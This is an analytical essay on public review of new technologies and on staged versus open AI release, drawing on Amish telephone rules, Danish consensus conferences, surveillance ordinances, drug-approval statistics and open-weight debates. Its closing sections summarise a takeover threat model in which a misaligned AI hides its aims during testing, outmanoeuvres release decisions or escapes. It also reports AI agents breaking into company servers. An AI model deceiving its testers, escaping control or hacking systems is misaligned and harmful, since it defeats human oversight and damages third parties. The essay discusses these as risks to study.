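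Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish quoted in WILL's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful*, says that Amish people try out a new device and leaders then decide whether it is acceptable. CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* describes the Amish as also using the rest of society as an experiment. This is sensible for a small group, but it works only if other people adopt the technology first.

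A 2007 study by Jameson Wetmore of Arizona State University, summarised on the website Peaceful Societies, found that the Amish ask whether a technology will strengthen or weaken their community and its values, and that they favour technologies that keep them visibly different from their neighbours. Many Amish workshops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine instead of electricity, and one minister said that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television that way.

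The telephone is the best-documented case. By 1912 ten companies were selling telephone service in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Some Amish families had party lines, shared by several farms, on which anyone could listen in. Around 1910 a woman picked up her receiver and heard two others gossiping about her. The quarrel reached the church, and the bishops and ministers decided that members had better not have telephones. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Amish man's account of the affair and reports that leaders also thought the telephone encouraged pride and brought members into contact with outsiders. Some members refused to give up their telephones. The church split and lost a fifth of its membership, although the group that left blames a dispute over shunning more than the telephone.

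The Old Order Mennonites, a related group, also argued over the telephone and reached different answers. In 1905 Jonas Martin, their bishop in Lancaster County, forbade members to own shares in telephone companies. Two years later his most conservative deacon pleaded with him to avoid a split, and he allowed telephones for everyone except the clergy. Mennonites in Ontario limited telephones to businesses, and those in Ohio and Indiana suffered a major division.

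Lancaster's Amish have kept telephones out of the home since 1910, according to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, but later accepted shared ones in small sheds between the farmhouses. The Seattle Times' *Technology calls* (2006) reported at least 12 such booths in southern Maryland. Members can make a business call or summon help without the telephone interrupting family life.

Leaders don't always get their way. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) describes a dispute in northern Indiana in the 1980s over kerosene refrigerators, which most members favoured and some church leaders opposed. Many churches adopted the refrigerators. By the end, one conservative bishop no longer held his post and a small group had left for Michigan.

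*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a more recent compromise, the "black-box phone", which Ems came across during three years of fieldwork. About 100 building crews left one settlement every day and needed to make calls on the road. Several ministers wanted members to give up mobile phones because they feared that private messages would help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would give them access to pornography. The black-box phone is a landline handset wired to a mobile connection and powered from a vehicle. It is deliberately bulky, the whole crew shares it, and it can't send texts or reach the internet.

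Amish review works as well as it does because the reviewers live with the consequences and can change the rules later, and because a household can remove a telephone after installing it. But the method depends on an authority that few outsiders would accept. Ems warns that shunning can be devastating and that Amish communities enforce strict gender roles and give children little formal education. The rules are also harder to enforce on pocket-sized devices. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones despite their church's rule against them. She attributes this to members' freedom to adapt rather than to hypocrisy, and she may well be right, but it means that a formal refusal no longer determines what people use.

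### Danish consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body, tried something similar on a national scale in 1987, when it held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. It invited a random sample of 2,000 people, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. Those interested wrote a letter about themselves and their motives, and the Board chose a panel of about 14 with a mix of ages, occupations and home regions.

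The panel spent two weekends preparing its questions. It also chose the experts from a planning committee's list. At the four-day conference, the experts answered in public and the panel questioned them further. The panel then wrote a joint statement and read it aloud to the experts, the audience and the press.

The panel had no power to approve or refuse anything, but Parliament sometimes moved toward a conference's conclusions. After the 1987 conference, it decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. After a 1989 conference on irradiating food to preserve it, Parliament adopted a policy against the practice for everything except dry spices. It might have done the same without the conferences.

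A later panel had less visible influence. In March 1999, 14 citizens considered genetically modified food and asked for very strict regulation rather than a ban. They wanted full information for consumers, rules against monopolies, and more public research money so that the authorities would know as much as the manufacturers. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) found no information on whether these recommendations influenced public policy. One of the public's main objections to such food was that it is unnatural, but members of the Danish parliament never raised that objection when they debated European legislation on genetic engineering.

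For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament. He concluded that public participation helps elected bodies assess a technology but cannot replace their own assessment.

The conferences may have been better at exposing disagreements among experts. Blok, who wrote *Experts on public trial* (2007), attended one in May 2003 on environmental economics, which includes weighing the costs and benefits of protecting nature in money. The economists presented their methods, and other experts challenged them. The citizens were not fully persuaded, which Blok thinks was largely because the economists failed to reflect on the values built into their own work. Economists reviewing each other's work would probably not have pressed this point. Still, the planning committee was made up of six to eight experts,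 who had a good deal of influence over which other experts the citizens could choose.

The Board held more than 20 conferences before the Danish government dissolved it in 2011. A private foundation continues its work, without the Board's status as a public institution.

### Police surveillance in American cities

Before American cities gave reviewers more formal power, their councils often approved police technology without understanding it. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) describes how Seattle's council approved a surveillance drone without realising it, and how Oakland's council spent two minutes on a centre linking all the city's surveillance systems.

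In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began a campaign for local laws that would require police to get council approval before using surveillance technology. Under the model law in ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit*, a department must give the council a report on the technology's impact and a proposed policy for its use at least 45 days before a public hearing. The city publishes both documents at least 30 days before the hearing, and the council votes after the hearing. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, Boston's law was the 22nd of its kind, and together the 22 laws covered nearly 18 million people when Boston's passed.

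Passing a law that requires review does not guarantee that a review will happen. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found that seven places were actively using their laws and four were not. Two laws were too new to judge, and she could not verify the status of the remaining law.

Councils that review police technology almost never reject it. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet that argues for these laws, counted one permanent rejection under seven Californian ordinances, and no order to stop using existing equipment. Santa Clara County had policies covering more than 130 types of technology, and the other six places averaged about ten policies each. One permanent rejection in roughly 190 reviews is a rate of about half of one per cent. Southerland's close study of two cities, in *Using Community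 Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, found similar results. Seattle had not rejected any of the technologies it had reviewed, and Berkeley's review commission had approved all four that it had reviewed.

A low refusal rate could mean that councils approve proposals without real scrutiny. It could also mean that police amend their proposals to get them approved, or never submit the worst ones. There is some evidence for all three explanations.

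In Seattle, an advisory group asked the city to cut the time police kept data from automatic licence plate readers from 90 days to 45. The council kept the 90-day limit but allowed access to the data only for specific criminal investigations. It didn't have to explain its decision, and one member of the group told Southerland that the council often rejected the group's advice.

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission had more success. In 2020 it objected to a $75,000 grant for cameras in Chinatown that would have shared footage with the police. The backers withdrew the proposal, so it would not appear in a count of refusals, and the money went to street lighting. While reviewing a crime analysis tool, the commission also discovered that the tool could try to predict crimes, and the council later banned predictive policing. One resident told the commission that police had used devices that mimic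 phone masts dozens of times in 2007, but only three times since the law took effect.

Oakland's police also ignored parts of the law. They failed to audit their licence plate readers or report on them to the council, and Brian Hofer, a privacy advocate, sued the city. All four cities in Southerland's study have banned particular technologies, mostly facial recognition, but their reviews mostly covered equipment that police already had. As in Collingridge's dilemma, it is easier to stop a purchase than to take away a tool officers use every day.

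Voters can also decide that review has gone too far. Supporters of the original law had wanted the public to decide, and in March 2024 San Franciscans voted for less review by passing Proposition E, 54.09% to 45.91% (Ballotpedia, *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*). The measure lets police use a new surveillance technology for at least a year before the city's legislators can disapprove the policy for it (City and County of San Francisco, 2024). Two years later, Police1 reported a poll in which 72% of residents supported police use of drones and live cameras in active investigations and 25% opposed it.

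### Mosquitoes with altered genes

Unlike a camera, which a city can take down, a million released mosquitoes can't be recaptured. The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes therefore recommends testing in phases, starting in the laboratory and moving to confined trials, small open releases, and finally wider use with monitoring. The developer should move to the next phase only if the results of the current one justify it.

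The British company Oxitec wanted to test genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. It planned to release males of *Aedes aegypti*, the species that spreads dengue and Zika. Males don't bite, and these carried a gene that would kill most of their offspring before adulthood. In August 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration found that a trial in Key Haven, a small community near Key West, would have no significant effect on the environment.

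That November the local authorities held two non-binding votes. About 65% of voters in Key Haven opposed the trial, but about 58% in Monroe County as a whole, which includes Key Haven, supported it. The mosquito control district's elected board decided to hold the trial elsewhere. Oxitec later switched to a newer strain, the Environmental Protection Agency approved a trial in 2020, and the first releases took place on other islands in 2021.

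Key Haven's refusal changed the trial's location but did not stop it. The two votes also show how much the result depends on who counts as the community. The people nearest the release rejected it, while a larger group, most of whom would have lived well away from it, approved it. Changing the site was a reasonable compromise for these insects because they rarely fly far and the added gene dies out unless the company keeps releasing more of them.

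A gene drive would remove that option. An animal normally passes each copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. If a drive works perfectly and does the insect no harm, it can spread quickly even from a low starting level. In a population that mates at random, a drive that starts as 1% of the copies of a gene would make up about 72% after seven generations, because the share without the drive is squared each generation. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 1%. A small trial could therefore become a full release by itself, and a village that had refused the mosquitoes would get them from one that had agreed.

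By 2025 nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild. The research group Target Malaria was working towards a release gradually in Burkina Faso. In 2019, with the agreement of the village of Bana, it released sterile males that had no gene drive. Despite the villagers' consent, the national government suspended the project in August 2025, soon after another release without a gene drive.

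### Public input into AI

AI developers have asked the public what rules a model should follow, but none has submitted a general-purpose model to a public vote before release.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The organisers turned the most widely supported suggestions into a "constitution", a written set of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written. Anthropic then trained a small model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in tests than the other and did about as well at language and mathematics. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this work.

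The experiment showed that a company can turn public opinion into training rules without making a model noticeably worse. But Anthropic chose the question and the method, and decided what to do with the answers. The participants had no say in whether to release anything.

Citizens' assemblies have considered broader questions with even less direct power over products. In early 2024, for example, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people to discuss European AI policy. A profession could also hold its own review, much as an Amish church does. Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) suggests that scholars should do this before they rely on AI summaries of research. The summaries might lead to more knowledge, but a generation of students might never learn to read and synthesise carefully for themselves.

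Opinion polls reach far more people but don't give them time to study the subject. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, asked about 3,100 US adults to choose between two priorities for government. Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, was the choice of 80%, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults that autumn and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Fast, unregulated development was favoured by 5%.

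The wording of both polls matters. Gallup paired its slower option with data security, which almost everybody likes, and neither option mentioned falling behind China or waiting longer for a new medicine. The Future of Life Institute asked about a technology that nobody has used, and its 64% combines people who want a condition with people who want a permanent ban. The polls are decent evidence that Americans don't want speed at the expense of safety rules, but they are little help in judging whether the public would hold back a particular model, or for how long.

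### Who takes part, how long it takes and whom it binds

Critics of public review object that organised interests can capture it, or that the wrong people take part. Lawfare describes how the mayors of St. Louis, Hartford and Northampton objected to proposed surveillance laws. In St. Louis the mayor's office produced a rival order and was slow to give the council information. In Seattle's reviews, an average of just nine members of the public commented on each technology. The city's assessment found that most participants were white and came from neighbourhoods with little reason to fear heavy surveillance.

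This is unsurprising, given what the city asked of them. The approved policy for police licence plate readers was 353 pages long, and the advocacy groups on the advisory body worked without pay. Random selection, as in Denmark, would help, although people willing to write a letter to join a panel are not quite typical either. Paying members and giving them independent technical staff would also help. Supporters can fairly ask critics to compare review with what it replaced, which in Oakland was a two-minute discussion. The harder problem is that review can make a technology more acceptable without changing it much. In the Californian fact sheet, an Oakland transport manager praises the commission because its endorsement helped his proposals "sail through" the council.

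The slowness of public review is a more serious difficulty for AI. Seattle listed 28 surveillance technologies for review in November 2017, and by September 2021 the council had approved eight of those used by police. Even a Danish panel, with its two preparatory weekends, would have struggled to finish in the 13 days that GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon each spent in restricted release.

Communities can avoid some of these problems by judging a type of use before anyone proposes a product, as Berkeley, Oakland and San Francisco did when they banned city use of facial recognition. A city could decide now whether an AI system may grade exams or refuse a benefit claim, and apply the decision to every later model. Supporters of a technology also have more reason to help reviewers finish if nobody may use it until the review is over. In San Francisco, police can keep using existing equipment during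 the review, so they benefit from delay.

A community's refusal also does not bind its neighbours. The ACLU of Northern California reports that Alameda, San Pablo and Culver City in California turned down contracts for licence plate readers. Their residents still drive through towns that have them. Similarly, the Amish can refuse to own cars, but they still have to share the road with them.

How much this weakens the case for review depends on where the harm comes from. The Amish objected mainly to the telephone's effects on the household that had one, so a local rule could deal with most of the problem. Local rules work much less well against a gene drive or harm done by users elsewhere. Even if a town sets rules for how its schools use a chatbot, a criminal abroad can still use the same model to attack the town's hospital.

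## The case for releasing quickly and widely

Public review makes a technology wait until reviewers accept it. Adam Thierer, a technology policy scholar at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, would reverse the burden of proof under a principle he calls permissionless innovation. In Technology Liberation Front's *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), he defines it as the principle that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. He says in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that the principle is "just about freedom" and calls the precautionary alternative "mother, may I".

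Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* predicts that a habit of precaution will lead to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let AI experiments go ahead unless there is a concrete, near-term threat, and use targeted laws against particular abuses. The White House took a similar position in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that decisions on the timing and scope of AI releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also cited a June 2 executive order that bars mandatory federal licensing.

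Under Thierer's exception, a developer can accept his rule and still hold back a model that wrote working attack code in tests, since the test results may be the compelling case. The rule is harder to apply when the harm would appear only after release. Brundage raised the same difficulty in his criticism of OpenAI.

The economic evidence is also less clear than Thierer suggests. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) describes the findings on European technology rules as mixed, but reports more consistent evidence that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. If so, a long restricted stage with a known end might do less economic damage than a short one with an unpredictable end.

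### The cost of delay

Supporters of quick release think regulators are too cautious because the harm from a bad approval is easier to see than the harm from a delay. Their best-documented case is drug approval. Reporters can find the people hurt by a harmful drug that a regulator approved, but patients who die while a good drug is delayed seem simply to have died of their disease.

Modern American drug testing owes much to thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* recounts how news of her role built support for stronger regulation. In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that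 a drug worked. *Orphans in the Market* explains that the FDA knew stricter testing could delay life-saving drugs but still chose to concentrate on evaluating drugs before they went on sale.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the amendments had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. A year later William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which new drugs reached American patients later than patients in other developed countries. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay arguing for faster approval, relies on both findings.

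Later papers estimate the years of life lost to delay. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* takes 27 trials in which a cancer drug lengthened survival and multiplies the extra survival by the number of patients who die each year. It finds that cutting a year from development and approval could have saved a median of 79,920 years of life worldwide per drug. *Unintended Regulatory Caused Early Death* examines bevacizumab, a bowel cancer drug that European regulators approved about 20 months after researchers reported the main trial in detail. It assumes that a tenth of new patients could have taken the drug and would have lived about four months longer. On those assumptions, 43,000 patients missed the drug over the 20 months and lost roughly 14,000 years of life in total.

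Both estimates start from drugs that turned out to work. They leave out the useless or harmful drugs that would also have reached patients sooner under a quicker system. A fair calculation has to count both the harm of delaying good drugs and the harm of approving bad ones, as Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) set out to do in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*

A drug trial typically compares patients who take the new drug with patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator approves the drug if the difference between the groups passes a threshold. By convention, the threshold leaves a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, and the trial includes enough patients to give an 80% chance of approving one that does. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, notes that these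 numbers came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less harm than in medicine.

In simplified form, they choose the trial that minimises:

expected cost = p × α × C₁ + (1 − p) × β × C₂

Here p is the chance, before the trial, that the drug is ineffective. If it is, α is the chance that the regulator approves it anyway and C₁ is the resulting harm. If the drug is effective, β is the chance that the regulator rejects it and C₂ is the resulting harm. Both harms are to present and future patients, and are based on American data about how much each disease shortens lives or makes them worse. The full model also counts people who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial, and it sets the number of patients along with the threshold.

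The middle column below gives results from the 2015 version. The last column is a separate illustration of a trial of conventional size with only the threshold changed.

| Disease | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Resulting chance of rejecting an effective one |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | About 1% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | About 3% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% | About 8% |
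| (Conventional threshold) | 2.5% | 20% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | About 29% |

The 2019 version gives thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Suppose 1,000 drugs go through trials of conventional size and half of them work. Raising the threshold from 2.5% to 27.9% would let through about 127 more ineffective drugs and about 93 more effective ones. That is a good exchange if rejecting an effective drug is at least 1.4 times as bad as approving a useless one with side effects, as it surely is for people who will soon die without treatment. Under the same method, the existing 2.5% threshold is slightly too lax for prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly.

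Thalidomide fits this pattern, since people who sleep badly can wait for a safer pill. But the threshold measures whether a drug works, and the problem with thalidomide was that it caused harm. A 1938 law already required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and Kelsey blocked thalidomide before the 1962 amendments passed. Her decision is strong evidence for checking safety in advance, and weaker evidence for requiring the proof of effectiveness that Peltzman criticised. Advance checks also miss some safety problems. *Drug safety* cites a count of 462 medicines withdrawn from the market in at least one country for safety reasons between 1953 and 2013.

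The FDA has responded to the complaints about delay. Over half of the products it approved between 1980 and 2022 had a special designation or went through an expedited pathway, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. However, Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the descriptions of the expedited programmes to suggest that the statistical threshold varied with the severity of the disease. In 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which Isakov and colleagues use. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, expresses some disappointment that the first approach the guidance proposes is still to fix the chance of approving an ineffective drug.

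Supporters of staged release can accept nearly all of this. Drug trials are a form of staged release, and the dispute is over how long the stages should last. The calculation implies that the wait should depend on what people lose by waiting, and few people lose much if a slightly better chatbot arrives two weeks late. But if a model sped up medical research and its benefits matched those of the median cancer drug in the estimate above, people would lose about 2,800 years of life during even a 13-day stage. A developer could avoid much of that loss by including medical researchers among the first users.

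The comparison with medicine is weakest where the risk falls on other people. A patient with pancreatic cancer who tries an unproven drug takes the risk and gets any benefit, but when a criminal uses an AI model to hack a hospital, the hospital's patients bear the risk and gain nothing from his access to the model.

### More users and more defenders

IBM engineer Chris Hay made a different argument for speed in 2026, while discussing OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. He would put everything out "in the wild", let everybody find the real problems, and then fix them. About 20 organisations reportedly had access to the model at the time. If one user in a thousand would encounter a particular fault, 20 testers have about a 2% chance of finding it, while 5,000 users have a more than 99% chance. A company's chosen testers also tend to resemble one another, so they may all miss the same fault.

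Defenders are also numerous. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24 whose signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, argues that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. It adds that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", which someone could breach or misuse without outsiders noticing. In the essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, points to the "long tail" of systems that no large security programme will reach. He writes that if one person had a superhuman cyber model, they could probably break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, they would use it to repair their own systems.

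OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but said this sort of government access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, offers their supporters a good example. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. A supporter of staging might answer that vetted access would have solved the problem, since a company can check a customer's identity even when a filter can't easily tell a defender from an attacker. But vetted access works only if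 the defender has registered before the attack.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter. In his reply he opposed a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they widen access and help competition. But he disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and treatments would take years to make and distribute even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

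Zuckerberg concedes some of this. He says biological risk calls for extra humility because there are few precedents, though he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. His proposals include something close to a restricted stage. He wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers can find and repair flaws in critical systems early. That would give selected defenders a head start, which is also the purpose of the restricted cyber releases. He differs from Anthropic mainly in that he wants the head start to happen during training, so that it hardly delays public release.

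Whether wide access favours defence seems to depend on how quickly people can use a discovery to protect themselves. A web company that learns of a flaw can often fix its own servers the same day. The owner of an old medical scanner may have to wait for the manufacturer, and meanwhile an attacker with the same AI model can exploit the flaw. The argument from many users also works better for hosted models than for downloaded weights, because modified copies are difficult to trace or reverse, as the open letter acknowledges. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company.

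### Marginal risk

Advocates of open models often complain that critics blame a new model for dangers that already existed. A chatbot that recites facts about a virus adds little danger if the same facts are on Wikipedia. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this complaint into a method based on marginal risk, which they define as the additional risk from intentional misuse that an open model creates beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to an earlier policy brief by Bommasani.

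Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. They judged the risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Older tools had already produced such images in large numbers,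 but open models let people without much skill target a particular person. The models can run on a phone, and users can easily remove any safeguards.

The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. It depended on two assumptions. One was that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit flaws makes doubtful. The other was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which is a reason to give them new models early.

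US policy initially moved in the direction Kapoor and colleagues favoured. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended monitoring the risks of open models instead of restricting them (Venzke, 2024, *NTIA's Balanced Approach*). OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. It had trained a version of the model to carry out malicious tasks and decided that this version was not substantially more dangerous than other available models.

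In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the baseline for judging marginal risk shifts with each release. Suppose each new open model adds 5% to the danger from those already available. Each release looks minor, but after fifteen the danger has more than doubled. Each developer can also excuse its release by pointing to the others. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed gpt-oss within weeks with models of similar ability, but without comparable evaluations. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, would prevent this drift. But it would also let a regulator forbid a model that adds little to what its rivals already offer, the kind of pointless restriction that the marginal risk standard was meant to avoid.

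The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm an open model will do later, because users keep modifying it. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

That seems about right, because marginal risk is most useful for judging a model similar to those already released. A tenth model with ordinary abilities adds little risk beyond that of the other nine, and restricting it mostly inconveniences its users. The first model with a dangerous new ability has no existing equivalent, so the same reasoning doesn't apply. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that their method cannot decide a release alone. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, count what society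 loses when a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Who gains from restricted access

In a staged release, someone has to choose the first users, and those users gain an advantage. In April, Waters pointed out in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* that a software company with access to Mythos Preview could tell customers it had checked its products with the model, while its rivals could not. He also quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said Anthropic did not have the computing capacity to serve everyone. Waters concluded that outsiders could not tell how much of the restriction came from caution and how much from self-interest.

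Zuckerberg argues mainly against concentrating power over AI. He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the same holds for businesses and governments, and that people with competing interests will check one another if they all have powerful AI. He rejects as "inherently problematic" the view that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe.

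Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions threaten innovation and liberty more than open models do. Scott Alexander, who says he is neutral, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* warns that if a country depends on one foreign supplier, that supplier's government could switch off its AI overnight. The fear has some basis, since in June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Chinese president Xi Jinping has presented his country's open-weight models as a fairer alternative to closed American ones, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

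Many of these advocates have a commercial interest in wide release. Nvidia and Microsoft benefit when more people run models, because they supply the chips and cloud computing. The Next Web reports that critics of Anthropic likewise attribute its preference for gated access to its business strategy. Masnick (2026), in *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI*, agrees with Zuckerberg about the danger of concentration but calls him the last person to trust with the remedy. These interests don't refute either side's arguments, but they are a good reason to have someone other than the seller set the conditions of release. Even Meta now accepts a check of this kind. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that an independent board will have the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether its models meet them.

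A supporter of staging can reply that a 13-day head start is too short to create a privileged class, and that the worry applies mainly to permanent tiers. Rules about who qualifies and a fixed date for wider access would address much of it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a similar arrangement, in which AI companies would get an exemption from competition law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

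Zuckerberg's lawyer example works because a good lawyer is an advantage only if the other side has a worse one. The same is true of many business uses of AI, such as negotiating a price, so wide access makes sense there. That reasoning doesn't apply to a weapon that can kill people whether or not they own one. Wide access is also far from shared power if everyone rents the same hosted model, because the owner can still change its behaviour or cut people off. Open weights avoid that problem and spare smaller firms the cost of training, which Kapoor and colleagues put at about $6 million for Meta's Llama 2 models. But they doubt that open models would do much to reduce the power of the few companies that dominate chips and computing, which anyone running a large model still needs.

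## The case for slowing development instead of release

Supporters of staged release and supporters of quick release both start from a finished model. A fourth view, which gained support in 2026, is that this is too late, because developers use a new model internally before outsiders can, partly to build the next one. On this view, the most important choices come before release, and people who want more time should slow down training and internal use.

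*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, tentatively recommends against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows development and internal deployment. Its author worries that holding back finished models does harm. The post appeared on AI Futures Notes, a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how people might lose control of AI.

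### How one model shapes the next

The post describes an AI takeover as the end of a cycle. A developer starts using a new, unreleased AI that can do AI research by itself. The developer uses it to build a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does. Otherwise, the developer puts it to work internally and the cycle repeats.

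One argument for slowing development instead of release is that a successor AI's goals depend on the AI that built it, which may be misaligned (pursuing goals nobody intended) or serve only a few people. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to that successor. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, after a public release, but a safety check at that point would be years too late.

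A developer could try to keep such a system from the public until it was safe. The post gives four reasons this would probably fail. The AI might behave well in tests to hide its aims, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competitors and governments would press for access to something so useful. The AI could also escape, or someone could steal it.

The case for slowing development depends heavily on how much AI already contributes to building AI. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Parts of that loop already exist. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, is the company's first public model rated "high"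 for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's Russian-language article *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

On the other hand, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning. In more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. People were still deciding what the next model should be like, so the claim that one model sets its successor's goals is a forecast. But a model that helps supervise training could already pass on faults that the staff overlook.

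### What a wider gap costs

The gap between a developer's internal and public models grows with the length of the release delay and the speed of development. If some measure of the developer's best model doubles every T months, and the public gets every model d months after the staff do, then the internal model is ahead by a factor of 2^(d/T) on that measure.

| Doubling time | Lead after a one-month delay | Lead after a four-month delay |
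|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.09 times | 1.41 times |
| 4 months | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 1.41 times | 4 times |

A four-month delay at the slowest of these speeds leaves the same gap as a one-month delay at the fastest. According to the post, this is why a delayed release is acceptable when development slows as well.

Officials, voters and outside researchers judge AI largely by the models they can use, so a wide gap between developers' internal models and public ones leaves them reacting to an outdated picture of what AI can do. The gap also limits the most capable systems to a few people and keeps them from others who could use them for safety research or to help groups reason and cooperate better. The author guesses that a limited release, such as Project Glasswing, lacks most of the benefits of a public one.

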